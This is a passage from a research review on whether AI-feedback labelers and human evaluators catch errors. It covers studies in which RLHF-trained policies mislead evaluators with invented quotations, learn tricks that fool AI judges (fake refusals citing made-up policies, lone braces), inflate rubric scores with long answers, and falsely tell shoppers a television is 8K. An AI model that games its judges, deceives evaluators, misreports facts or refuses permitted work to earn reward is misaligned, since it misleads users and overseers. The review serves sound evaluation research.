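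Ordinary crowdworkers agreed much less. Nahum and colleagues asked three Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether each of 400 texts was consistent with a source, and the workers' kappa was only 0.07. The two researchers reached 0.49 on the disputed cases before discussion and 0.85 afterward, although those cases were presumably harder than average. Nahum and colleagues deliberately recruited workers without special training, and note that selected and trained crowdworkers might do better.

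Even attentive experts need to look things up for some material. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) asked medical professionals to review sections of chatbot answers that earlier checks had marked as possibly wrong. In 12% of their decisions, they said they needed information beyond what they already knew, and most of those cases involved potentially major errors. Reviewers had missed both major and minor errors on the first pass. Medical accuracy is harder to judge in this respect than a summary's faithfulness, because a rater checking a summary has the source in front of them.

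### Where detection stands in 2026

The detector scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. On StorySumm, the best automatic method, in which GPT-4 checked one claim at a time, reached a balanced accuracy of 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors scored between 45% and 58% on FaithBench, partly because Bao and colleagues had picked cases that were difficult for detectors.

Newer models do much better, though on different and often easier material. In the audit by Atasoy and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 86% to 89% of the original labels and 90% to 96% of the revised ones. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the small open models that Zhang and colleagues tested, disagreed with a careful human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences.

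Kochelka and colleagues tested stronger models as judges of sentences written from lists of facts. The researchers scored the faithfulness of 648 outputs from 1 to 5, used 540 of them to refine the judges' instructions, and kept 108 for a final test. In that test, Claude Opus 5 had a weighted kappa of 0.76 with the human scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was about the same. Each model gave the same score as the researchers about 70% of the time. These models agreed with careful human judgment far better than the Mechanical Turk workers did in the StorySumm and Nahum studies, but checking a sentence against a short list of facts is easier than checking a summary against a story.

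The quality of AI feedback also depends on how the developer asks for it. Song and colleagues compared several ways of having Llama 3 70B, an open Meta model, give feedback on summaries. When the model gave a single overall score, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with detailed human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.65 when the model judged faithfulness sentence by sentence and checked separately for each key fact. An RLAIF labeler that gives one overall preference may therefore miss errors that the same model would catch if it checked each claim.

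Even a good AI judge can have biases that its overall agreement with humans doesn't reveal. Kimi K3, the main judge that Kochelka and colleagues used, scored outputs 0.35 points higher than the researchers did when the facts in the list were true and 0.16 points higher when they were false. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was within one point of the human score on 81% of the outputs used to refine the instructions, but in its scores, false facts appeared to reduce the models' faithfulness three to four times as much as in Kimi's. A researcher with only DeepSeek's scores would have mistaken part of the judge's bias for a weakness in the models that wrote the sentences.

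The errors may be getting harder for people to see. In the StorySumm sentence-by-sentence check, workers identified 15 unfaithful summaries from the older group of models, and all three workers caught the same error in 9 of them. For the newer group, all three caught the same error in only 5 of 20. However, the newer models summarized different and longer stories, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

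## Whether training on a proxy teaches models to mislead evaluators

An agreement rate measures how often the labeler and people agree on a fixed set of answers, but reinforcement learning changes the answers. Training makes the answers that the labeler scores highly more common, whether or not they deserve the score. A labeler that agrees well with people on a policy's early answers may therefore agree with them much less on its later ones. Or people and the labeler may overrate the same answers, in which case the human win rate will rise even though the answers haven't improved.

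### How optimization finds a labeler's mistakes

Under the standard penalty for moving away from the supervised model, the policy that earns the most reward gives answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 1% of the supervised model's answers contain a trick that the labeler mistakenly scores at 2, while all the other answers score 0. If $\beta$ is 0.4, training multiplies the odds of a trick answer by $e^5$, or about 148, and the share of such answers rises from 1% to 60%. The labeler is no worse than before, but its one mistake now affects most of what the policy writes. Real training stops short of this optimum, though it moves in the same direction.

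Responses that trick an AI judge can be so rare before reinforcement learning that no ordinary validation would include them. For example, some AI judges of mathematics accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, searched for 14 such patterns in 174,760 responses generated by their policy before reinforcement learning and found only 19 examples.

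Agreement between a judge and humans can also fall because the judge's instructions were overfit to a small sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge's instructions on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them 51.9% of the time. A developer should rule out this kind of overfitting before blaming a drop in agreement on the policy.

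### Three rewards, two tasks

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are misled by a policy trained on a proxy reward. They distinguish three rewards. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the score that the policy learns to raise. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of an evaluator with limited time. The oracle reward, $R^*$, is correctness, the target standard. Because developers build $R^{\text{train}}$ to imitate human judgment, a policy that exploits flaws in $R^{\text{train}}$ might also raise $R^{\text{human}}$ without improving $R^*$. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

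For the reading task, the policy chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Several people working without time limits had already determined the correct answers. For the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

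The researchers trained the reading policy against one of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators check programs. People in a pilot study usually ran a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so training rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests.

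The evaluators were better qualified than most crowdworkers. The 35 readers, hired through Upwork, were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The ten programmers were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. In both groups, the researchers had dismissed people who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, and they paid more for correct verdicts. Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per dataset without knowing whether each answer came from before or after reinforcement learning.

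Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. A passage would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so readers could look up a quotation but couldn't read the whole passage.

| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
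| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

The first two columns also reveal where the extra approval went. Let $A$ be the approval rate, $E$ the evaluators' error rate and $C$ the share of answers that are correct. Evaluators err by rejecting right answers or approving wrong ones, so $A + E$ counts every right answer once and every wrongly approved answer twice. The share of all answers that are wrong but approved is therefore

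$$W = \frac{A + E - C}{2}$$

If correctness stayed the same, $W$ rose by about 14 points in programming, which accounts for the entire rise in approval. With the task-specific reading model, $W$ rose by 10.8 points while approval rose by only 6.0, so evaluators must also have approved fewer right answers. Their final error rate with that model was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, although the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

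Lack of effort doesn't explain the results. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment.

Before training, the reading policy often fabricated irrelevant evidence or argued for both answers at once. Afterward, its fabrications were more convincing. In one answer about open-access publishing, it invented quotations with precise economic figures, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The programs also became harder to read after training, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One incorrect program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

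Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed training signals caused most of the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### An automatic signal that resembled people

The programming experiment is the closest to RLAIF because its reward used no human labels. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. A developer who validated the reward in the usual way, by comparing it with human judgments, would probably have approved it.

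The evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness, so the automatic signal predicted what people would accept better than correctness did. People and the signal both relied on simple inputs, and training produced programs that handled simple inputs and failed on others. Human evaluation became less accurate as the policy got better at earning reward.

The researchers deliberately modeled the signal on the evaluators' shortcut. A language model that labels programs would have its own biases, and people might catch more of the errors it rewards. The study also reports only one correlation, not separate ones for programs from before and after training, so it doesn't show whether agreement fell.

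### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to extend the original study to AI feedback. When they reran the reading experiment, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The supervised model it started from already answered B 88.5% of the time. They found two serious problems in the code.

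The code cut the passages so short during training that the policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information. The reward models also didn't receive the passage. They scored an argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they couldn't penalize invented quotations. Training could therefore improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

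Chandna and colleagues then repaired the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%.

A further run kept the newer model and the reasoning but restored the original flaws, giving the policy shortened passages and the reward model no passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the passage produced most of the gain. But accuracy did not fall as it had in the rerun of the original code, so the newer model or the reasoning had some effect too. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and by that definition this run showed none. The result is less clear under Wen and colleagues'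 hypothesis, which requires only that reward rise without a matching gain in correctness.

The critique also has gaps, which its authors acknowledge. They repaired only one of the three experiments, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how persuasive the repaired policy's remaining wrong answers are.

Even if training made wrong answers as persuasive as in the original study, evaluators would approve fewer of them in total, because the model gave far fewer. Before training, 51% of the answers in the repaired experiment were wrong. If evaluators approved 46.7% of those, approved wrong answers would make up 24% of all answers. After training, 28% were wrong, and if evaluators approved 70.2% of those, the figure would be 20%.

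Chandna and colleagues found that the code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which was one reason the programs were hard to judge. They didn't rerun the experiment. They said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of its result, but that ruling this out would take more analysis.

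### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that both choices were realistic. They said that common reinforcement learning software cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to use long passages, although the leading labs may be able to. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source, as some earlier research had done. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

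The comparison with busy people is only partly convincing. The human evaluators had the whole passage and could look up a quotation in three minutes, but the reward model couldn't look up anything. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier research had other sources of information. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but the paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't discuss the omission or the shortened passages.

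The critique doesn't dispute that the thirty-five readers and ten programmers approved more wrong answers after the models' training. Their judgments show that approval can rise by 6 to 14 points with almost no gain in correctness, so rising approval doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

The claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead evaluators by default doesn't hold for the reading task. The repaired experiment suggests that a policy will mostly learn to answer correctly when it has the information to do so and the reward model has the information to judge the answer. The programming result is stronger evidence for the claim because the training signal plausibly imitated how people check code, though the size of the effect is uncertain because the problems were shortened. Both sides agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues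 note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, such as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

For RLAIF, the dispute raises the question of what information the AI labeler is given. A labeler without the source text, the test results or the outcome of the advice has the same limitation as the reward model that was not given the passage.

### Tricks that work on models

Several experiments since then have trained policies directly against AI judges. These policies often learned tricks that people would spot at once.

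In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied the problem in a controlled setting, treating OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the source of correct scores. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, trained policies to score well with those judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training didn't predict how gpt-oss-120b would score the policies trained against that judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its scores immediately had an agreement of 0.88, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Policies trained against it reached nearly the maximum score from that judge while gpt-oss-120b scored them lower and lower. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring had slightly lower agreement, at 0.86, yet a Llama policy trained against it earned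 very high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers read that policy's answers and found that it had learned to refuse. When asked for an essay on habits a person should change to become successful, it replied that platform policy prohibited such writing. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal and made up a policy banning the request. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples and found the same strategy in all of them. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to a Google model's about 90% of the time on a standard benchmark. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't stop it.

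Nobody ran a human evaluation, but a person who asked for an essay and got a refusal could probably object without any expertise. GPT-4.1 did not flag the problem, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b and may share some of its weaknesses. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar result by Zhou, whose policies passed an AI judge increasingly often on school mathematics problems while their accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also missed the policies' errors.

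Lyu and colleagues explain why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the trick's *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of responses that use the trick, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the trick as correct. With 256 responses per step, if 2% of them use the trick and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the trick is rewarded about three times per step.

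The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first trick it adopted was the one with the highest exposure, while the judge's false-positive rate alone predicted the right trick in only six. The judge that was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9%, compared with 93.3% for another judge) accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

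These policies were small, and the researchers had planted the tricks in their fine-tuning data. None of the control runs, which had no planted tricks, led to exploitation within 300 steps. Exploitation also happened only on hard problems. When a policy's honest attempts rarely earn a reward, an accepted trick scores higher than most of its other attempts, so training reinforces it more strongly. The unanswerable reading questions in Wen and colleagues' study may have had a similar effect.

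### Checklists that reward more text

Other developers give the AI judge a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for each prompt, and reward the policy for each criterion the judge marks as met. This produces errors that people might find harder to notice than a refusal or a stray brace.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions. One of their judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria before training. The researchers then checked how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met during training. This share rose from 39% early in medical training to 65% by the end. With a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

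New credits will always include many mistakes, because a wrong "met" after an earlier "not met" counts as a new credit. The starting figure of 39% is therefore not comparable with the 82.9% agreement rate. The rise to 65% is better evidence that the policy was drifting toward answers its judge overrated.

Even the better judge didn't solve the problem. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained medical policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. It rated the trained policy as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and a policy can satisfy those criteria by writing more.

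*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same split using criteria written by physicians and not used in training. The small policy's score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to only "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Grouping the same criteria so that several had to be met at once recovered about a third of the loss, but making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it.

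AI judges did the scoring in both studies, so we don't know whether patients would have preferred the long answers, though the evidence on length suggests that some would. The damage also varied by subject. On writing tasks, two AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the policy trained on rubrics to the original model.

Judges may remain more reliable when the policy isn't trained against them. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses sampled from 11 models during training. They didn't know the scores from the study's evaluation judge, which was separate from the judge that supplied the reward. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 between the evaluation judge and the researchers, and 0.807 among the researchers. The responses covered a wide range of harmfulness, which makes high agreement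 easier to reach.

### A shopping assistant that customers liked

Very few studies combine an AI labeler, human evaluators and a measure of whether the policy actually helped. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the trained policy won about 85% of the human comparisons and 83% of the AI ones, excluding ties. These win rates are evidence of the policy's appeal, but the comparison did not separately measure correctness.

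Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did include such a measure in *RLHS*. They trained a shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B using preferences from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which played the customer. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer couldn't. One version learned from ratings the simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and another from ratings given after it had also found out whether the product met the customer's needs. The paper calls the first version RLHF, but it is really RLAIF, because a language model supplied the labels.

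Two hundred people then each used one of the two versions in a shopping scenario. They had to find a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They asked the assistant questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and could return it.

The researchers scored each decision by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored the maximum of 1.

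| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants tied in the usual human evaluation, but customers of the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a related model told a customer that a television was 8K and the cheapest suitable option, although the product information didn't include its resolution.

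Liang and colleagues had checked their AI labeler against people. In ten scenarios from the training set, 30 people each compared two stores' assistants, and the labeler chose the same store as the majority every time. With only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%. But a larger test wouldn't have exposed the problem, because neither the people nor the labeler could see the product information, so both could choose the assistant that sounded more helpful even when the other one was more helpful.

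The human study compared two trained assistants but didn't include the model they started from, so it doesn't show that training on immediate ratings made the assistant worse for customers. The evidence for that comes from simulated customers, whose satisfaction rose steadily as a Llama 2 model was trained while their true utility fell below zero. The shopping in the human study was also artificial, and real customers could often check a product's resolution on its own page.

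## Evaluation designs that can catch what preference votes miss

Customers rated the two shopping assistants almost equally, and the gap between them showed up only because the researchers knew which products had the required feature. Developers can build similar knowledge into other evaluations, but each method takes money or expert time and catches only some errors.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure how often evaluators notice errors by planting some and counting how many they find. Wu and Aji did this with their wrong answers to general questions. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI did it in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) with short summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. For each passage, a labeler wrote an honest summary and a misleading one with a hard-to-spot flaw, and recorded the flaw. Other labelers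 then listed every problem they could find, with no time limit. The summary's writer checked their lists and found the planted flaw in 27% of cases, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

These labelers were looking for flaws. Evaluators who only have to pick the better of two summaries probably notice fewer.

A detection rate makes a win rate easier to interpret. In the earlier example of a policy that fabricates details in a share $f$ of its summaries, an accurate rival wins with probability $p = (1+fd)/2$, where $d$ is the share of fabrications that evaluators notice. Rearranging gives

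$$f = \frac{2p-1}{d}$$

If $d$ is 0.27 and the accurate policy wins 51% of the time, the other policy fabricates details in about 7% of its summaries. But with 2,000 comparisons, the true win rate could be as high as 53%, which would make the fabrication rate $f$ 22%. A developer who has measured $d$ can therefore calculate how high the fabrication rate could be when two policies appear to tie.

This test only works if the planted errors resemble the policy's own. Flaws that a person designed to mislead may be harder to spot than a model's ordinary mistakes, and nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of. The test also needs some clean answers, because people report problems that aren't there. The writers in the OpenAI study rejected 27% of the problems that unaided labelers listed. Most of the work is writing and checking the items. About 80 misleading answers are enough for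 a standard error of 5 points, and halving the standard error takes four times as many.

### Marking facts one sentence at a time

Evaluators can also judge accuracy separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters used web research to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. The researchers sorted the verdicts into "accurate" and "inaccurate", then compared them with labels from more reliable raters. Individual raters matched those labels 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote did so 80.6% of the time.

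This procedure can catch a false sentence in an answer that people like overall, but it misses omissions because there is no sentence to mark. It also depends on raters checking the claims. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers apparently didn't, and asking them about accuracy helped little.

Jain and colleagues' raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, so a three-sentence summary would take one rater about 7 minutes. The majority votes used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, which would bring the total rater time to about 40 minutes.

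Practice seems to help. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy was 82.7%, though some raters may have seen a few of the sentences before. A developer who recruits new people for every test probably loses some of this skill.

### Questions with known answers

For some tasks, the developer already has the right answers or can check responses with a program. Either method catches a wrong final answer, however persuasive it sounds. Wen and colleagues could tell that approval had risen but correctness had not because they had an answer key for the reading questions and tests for the programs. Writing an answer key can be expensive, but using it to test each new version of the policy costs very little.

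A developer can also use an answer key to test the judges, by having the AI labeler and the human evaluators answer the same questions. This gives each judge's error rate and how often both are wrong, which can't be worked out from agreement rates alone. In Xu and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 31.1% of test questions, and people's majority answer was also wrong on most of these, or 22.2% of all questions. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 15.6% of questions, so the error covariance, $c$, was about 0.07.

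Accuracy varied much more between tasks than the averages suggest. People were slightly more accurate than the model at judging conversations in which a chatbot might have a hidden agenda (83.3% against 81.7%), but far less accurate on a set of difficult reasoning problems (29.7% against 61.6%), so a developer who wants to know how well people check summaries needs test questions about summaries.

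Many qualities can't be checked against an answer key, and a policy can get the final answer right for bad reasons. Public test questions may also have been in the model's training data, a risk that Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their study. Tests also become less informative as models improve. GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of one set of factual questions correctly, so the researchers left that set out of their main analysis.

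### Auditing pairs on which the judges agree

When there is no answer key, experts can work out the right answers for a sample. Suppose a developer has the human evaluators judge some of the same answer pairs as the AI labeler, and the two agree on 78%. As the two 78% cases showed, each judge could be right 87.4% of the time with independent errors, or right 75% of the time with many shared errors.

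The developer draws 200 pairs at random from those the judges agreed on, and experts decide which answer is better without seeing either verdict. The table shows how many errors to expect, along with the result of auditing 200 disagreements instead.

| What the experts check | Independent errors, 87.4% accuracy | Shared errors, 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 agreements: both judges wrong | About 4 | About 36 |
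| 200 disagreements: labeler wrong | About 100 | About 100 |

Allowing for chance, the first count would usually fall between 1 and 8 and the second between 25 and 47, so 200 pairs are plenty to tell the cases apart. Auditing only the disagreements would not reveal the difference.

Auditing both groups gives an estimate of the labeler's accuracy. If $A$ is the agreement rate, $w$ the share of agreements that are wrong and $s$ the share of disagreements where the labeler is right, then

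$$\text{accuracy} = A(1-w) + (1-A)s$$

With shared errors, this comes to $0.78 \times 0.82 + 0.22 \times 0.5$, or 75%.

At Song and colleagues' figure of about $15 for a detailed rating of one summary, rating both summaries in 200 pairs would cost around $6,000. Each label is expensive, but the total is small compared with the cost of training a policy on tens of thousands of bad labels.

The experts will also make mistakes. If they get 5% of pairs wrong at random, they would report about 14 errors in the first case and 42 in the second. The cases would still look different, but the first count would be more than three times the true number, so a second expert should recheck every reported error and some of the pairs that passed. The audit fails if the experts tend to miss the same errors as the judges. Giving them the source text, more time and a way to look things up makes that less likely.

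### Sending experts to disagreements

Some recent work sends experts to exactly the cases that this audit leaves out. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, wanted models to sort tutors' remarks in mathematics lessons into 29 kinds of teaching move. Six models from different companies labeled 6,595 remarks using the first draft of the experts' instructions. The researchers then scored how much the models disagreed about each remark:

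$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the $n$ models that chose label $c$. The score is 0 if all six models choose the same label and 1 if they all choose different ones.

Two education experts each labeled 60 contested remarks and explained their choices, without seeing what the models had chosen. GPT-5.6 Sol used the explanations to rewrite the labeling instructions. With the new version, the models' combined labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of 4,032 other remarks, up from 53.4% with the first draft. The match rate was 57.8% with instructions that the experts had refined by hand over six months.

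Each expert spent about 2.8 hours labeling, but they did it after those six months, when they already knew the material very well. The same two people had also produced the answer key. The study therefore doesn't show that three hours of labeling can replace those six months.

Disagreement between models is a sensible way to find unclear instructions, because models that interpret a vague rule differently will choose different labels. It is much less useful for finding errors that all the models make. On the ten labels with the least disagreement, the models' F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly applied labels and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.66 with the first draft and 0.73 with the best revision.

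Jain and colleagues' results show a similar limit when a model's confidence is used to choose what people review. They ran an AI fact-checker many times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. People judged the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. But by the paper's figures, about 125 of the fact-checker's roughly 236 errors were in the 1,638 sentences that people didn't review. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

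Expert time spent on disagreements can improve a labeler. Estimating how often the labeler is wrong takes a random sample that includes agreements.

### AI help for human raters

Developers can also use AI to help ordinary raters find errors, but Shi and colleagues' results suggested a risk that raters will judge less independently even as they become more skilled.

Saunders and colleagues showed some labelers eight model-written criticisms of each summary. These labelers listed about 50% more problems than unaided ones, and they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided labelers. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the listed problems valid, about the same as without help, so the labelers weren't simply accepting bad suggestions. Most of the additional problems were minor, and many were omissions, but the labelers also found more serious errors and inaccuracies.

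Most of the problems that aided labelers listed came straight from the model, and the labelers edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they adopted. The model had also written some of the summaries it critiqued. If it doesn't detect a flaw in its own summary, it can't point it out, and a labeler who relies on its list may not look further. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws they didn't describe. They had first tried helping labelers compare answers but found that task harder to work with, so their main result is about listing flaws and may not carry over to preference votes.

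Showing evaluators suggested verdicts is riskier than showing them suggested criticisms. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, most of whom labeled the themes in conversations about health and vaccination. Five workers judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Workers without help applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, they applied between 81% and 87% of them.

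The suggestions didn't save time, but the workers felt more confident. They failed basic comprehension checks at about the same rate as before, so those checks wouldn't have revealed that the labels had shifted. The workers also appeared to agree more. When the suggested labels were already highlighted, all five workers applied 38% of them, compared with 8% without suggestions.

GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions, even though GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. The themes were partly a matter of interpretation, so some suggestions may have improved the workers' labels. But a developer couldn't use the higher score as independent evidence that GPT-4 was right.

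How AI help affects raters' accuracy depends heavily on what the assistant shows them. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of help on sentences where their fact-checker was unsure. Showing raters only search results and quotations from web pages raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. When the assistant also gave its reasoning and verdicts, raters did even better where the verdict was right, reaching 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Evidence alone seems to have helped raters judge the sentences without making them much more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

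Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall than when they worked alone.

Xu and colleagues tested another kind of help, in which people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's top answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. If human evaluation is meant to catch an AI labeler's errors, accuracy on the items the labeler got wrong is the most relevant result, and a developer should report it separately.

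### Raters who use chatbots unasked

Raters can also get AI help that the developer never offered. The best recent figures come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), based on a short survey about drones and privacy run in July and August 2025. All participants lived in the United States and had approval ratings above 98%. The researchers recorded copying, pasting and typing. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once for every written answer, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a site popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

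These are estimates, since nobody knows for certain who used a chatbot. The Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, some people may have ticked the box about AI use without reading it, and 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so they may not all have acted independently.

The survey also asked for written answers, which a chatbot can produce in seconds. Preference rating needs only a click, so using a chatbot saves raters less effort but also leaves less evidence. The rate of chatbot use could therefore be quite different from the survey's.

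The usual precautions against participants using AI work unevenly. When the researchers asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody for using it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful. The researchers estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

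Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers for written responses, and 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a model. The most common purpose of their studies, named by 58 of the 100, was evaluating model outputs. Of the 44, 28 said that unusually fast work had been a sign. But the people whom Xu and Malkin flagged were, if anything, slower than the others, with a median time of about 10 minutes compared with 6. Screening out fast workers may therefore miss many chatbot users.

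Chatbot use by evaluators matters for RLAIF because their verdicts may then come partly from the same kind of model as the labeler. In the case with shared errors, people catch 44% of the labeler's mistakes. Suppose some evaluators instead give the task to the labeler's own model and submit its verdicts. If 8% of verdicts come from the model, the evaluators catch about 40% of the mistakes, and if 83.7% do, they catch about 7%. This is close to the worst case, since a different model would catch some of the labeler's errors. As evaluators caught fewer mistakes, their agreement with the labeler would rise, making the labels look better.

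### Correcting an AI judge with a small trusted sample

A developer who can afford only a few hundred expert labels can combine them with thousands of cheap ones. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. As *Noisy but Valid* (2026) explains, it uses a limited number of clean labels together with many imperfect ones. To estimate how often a policy writes unfaithful summaries, the developer calculates

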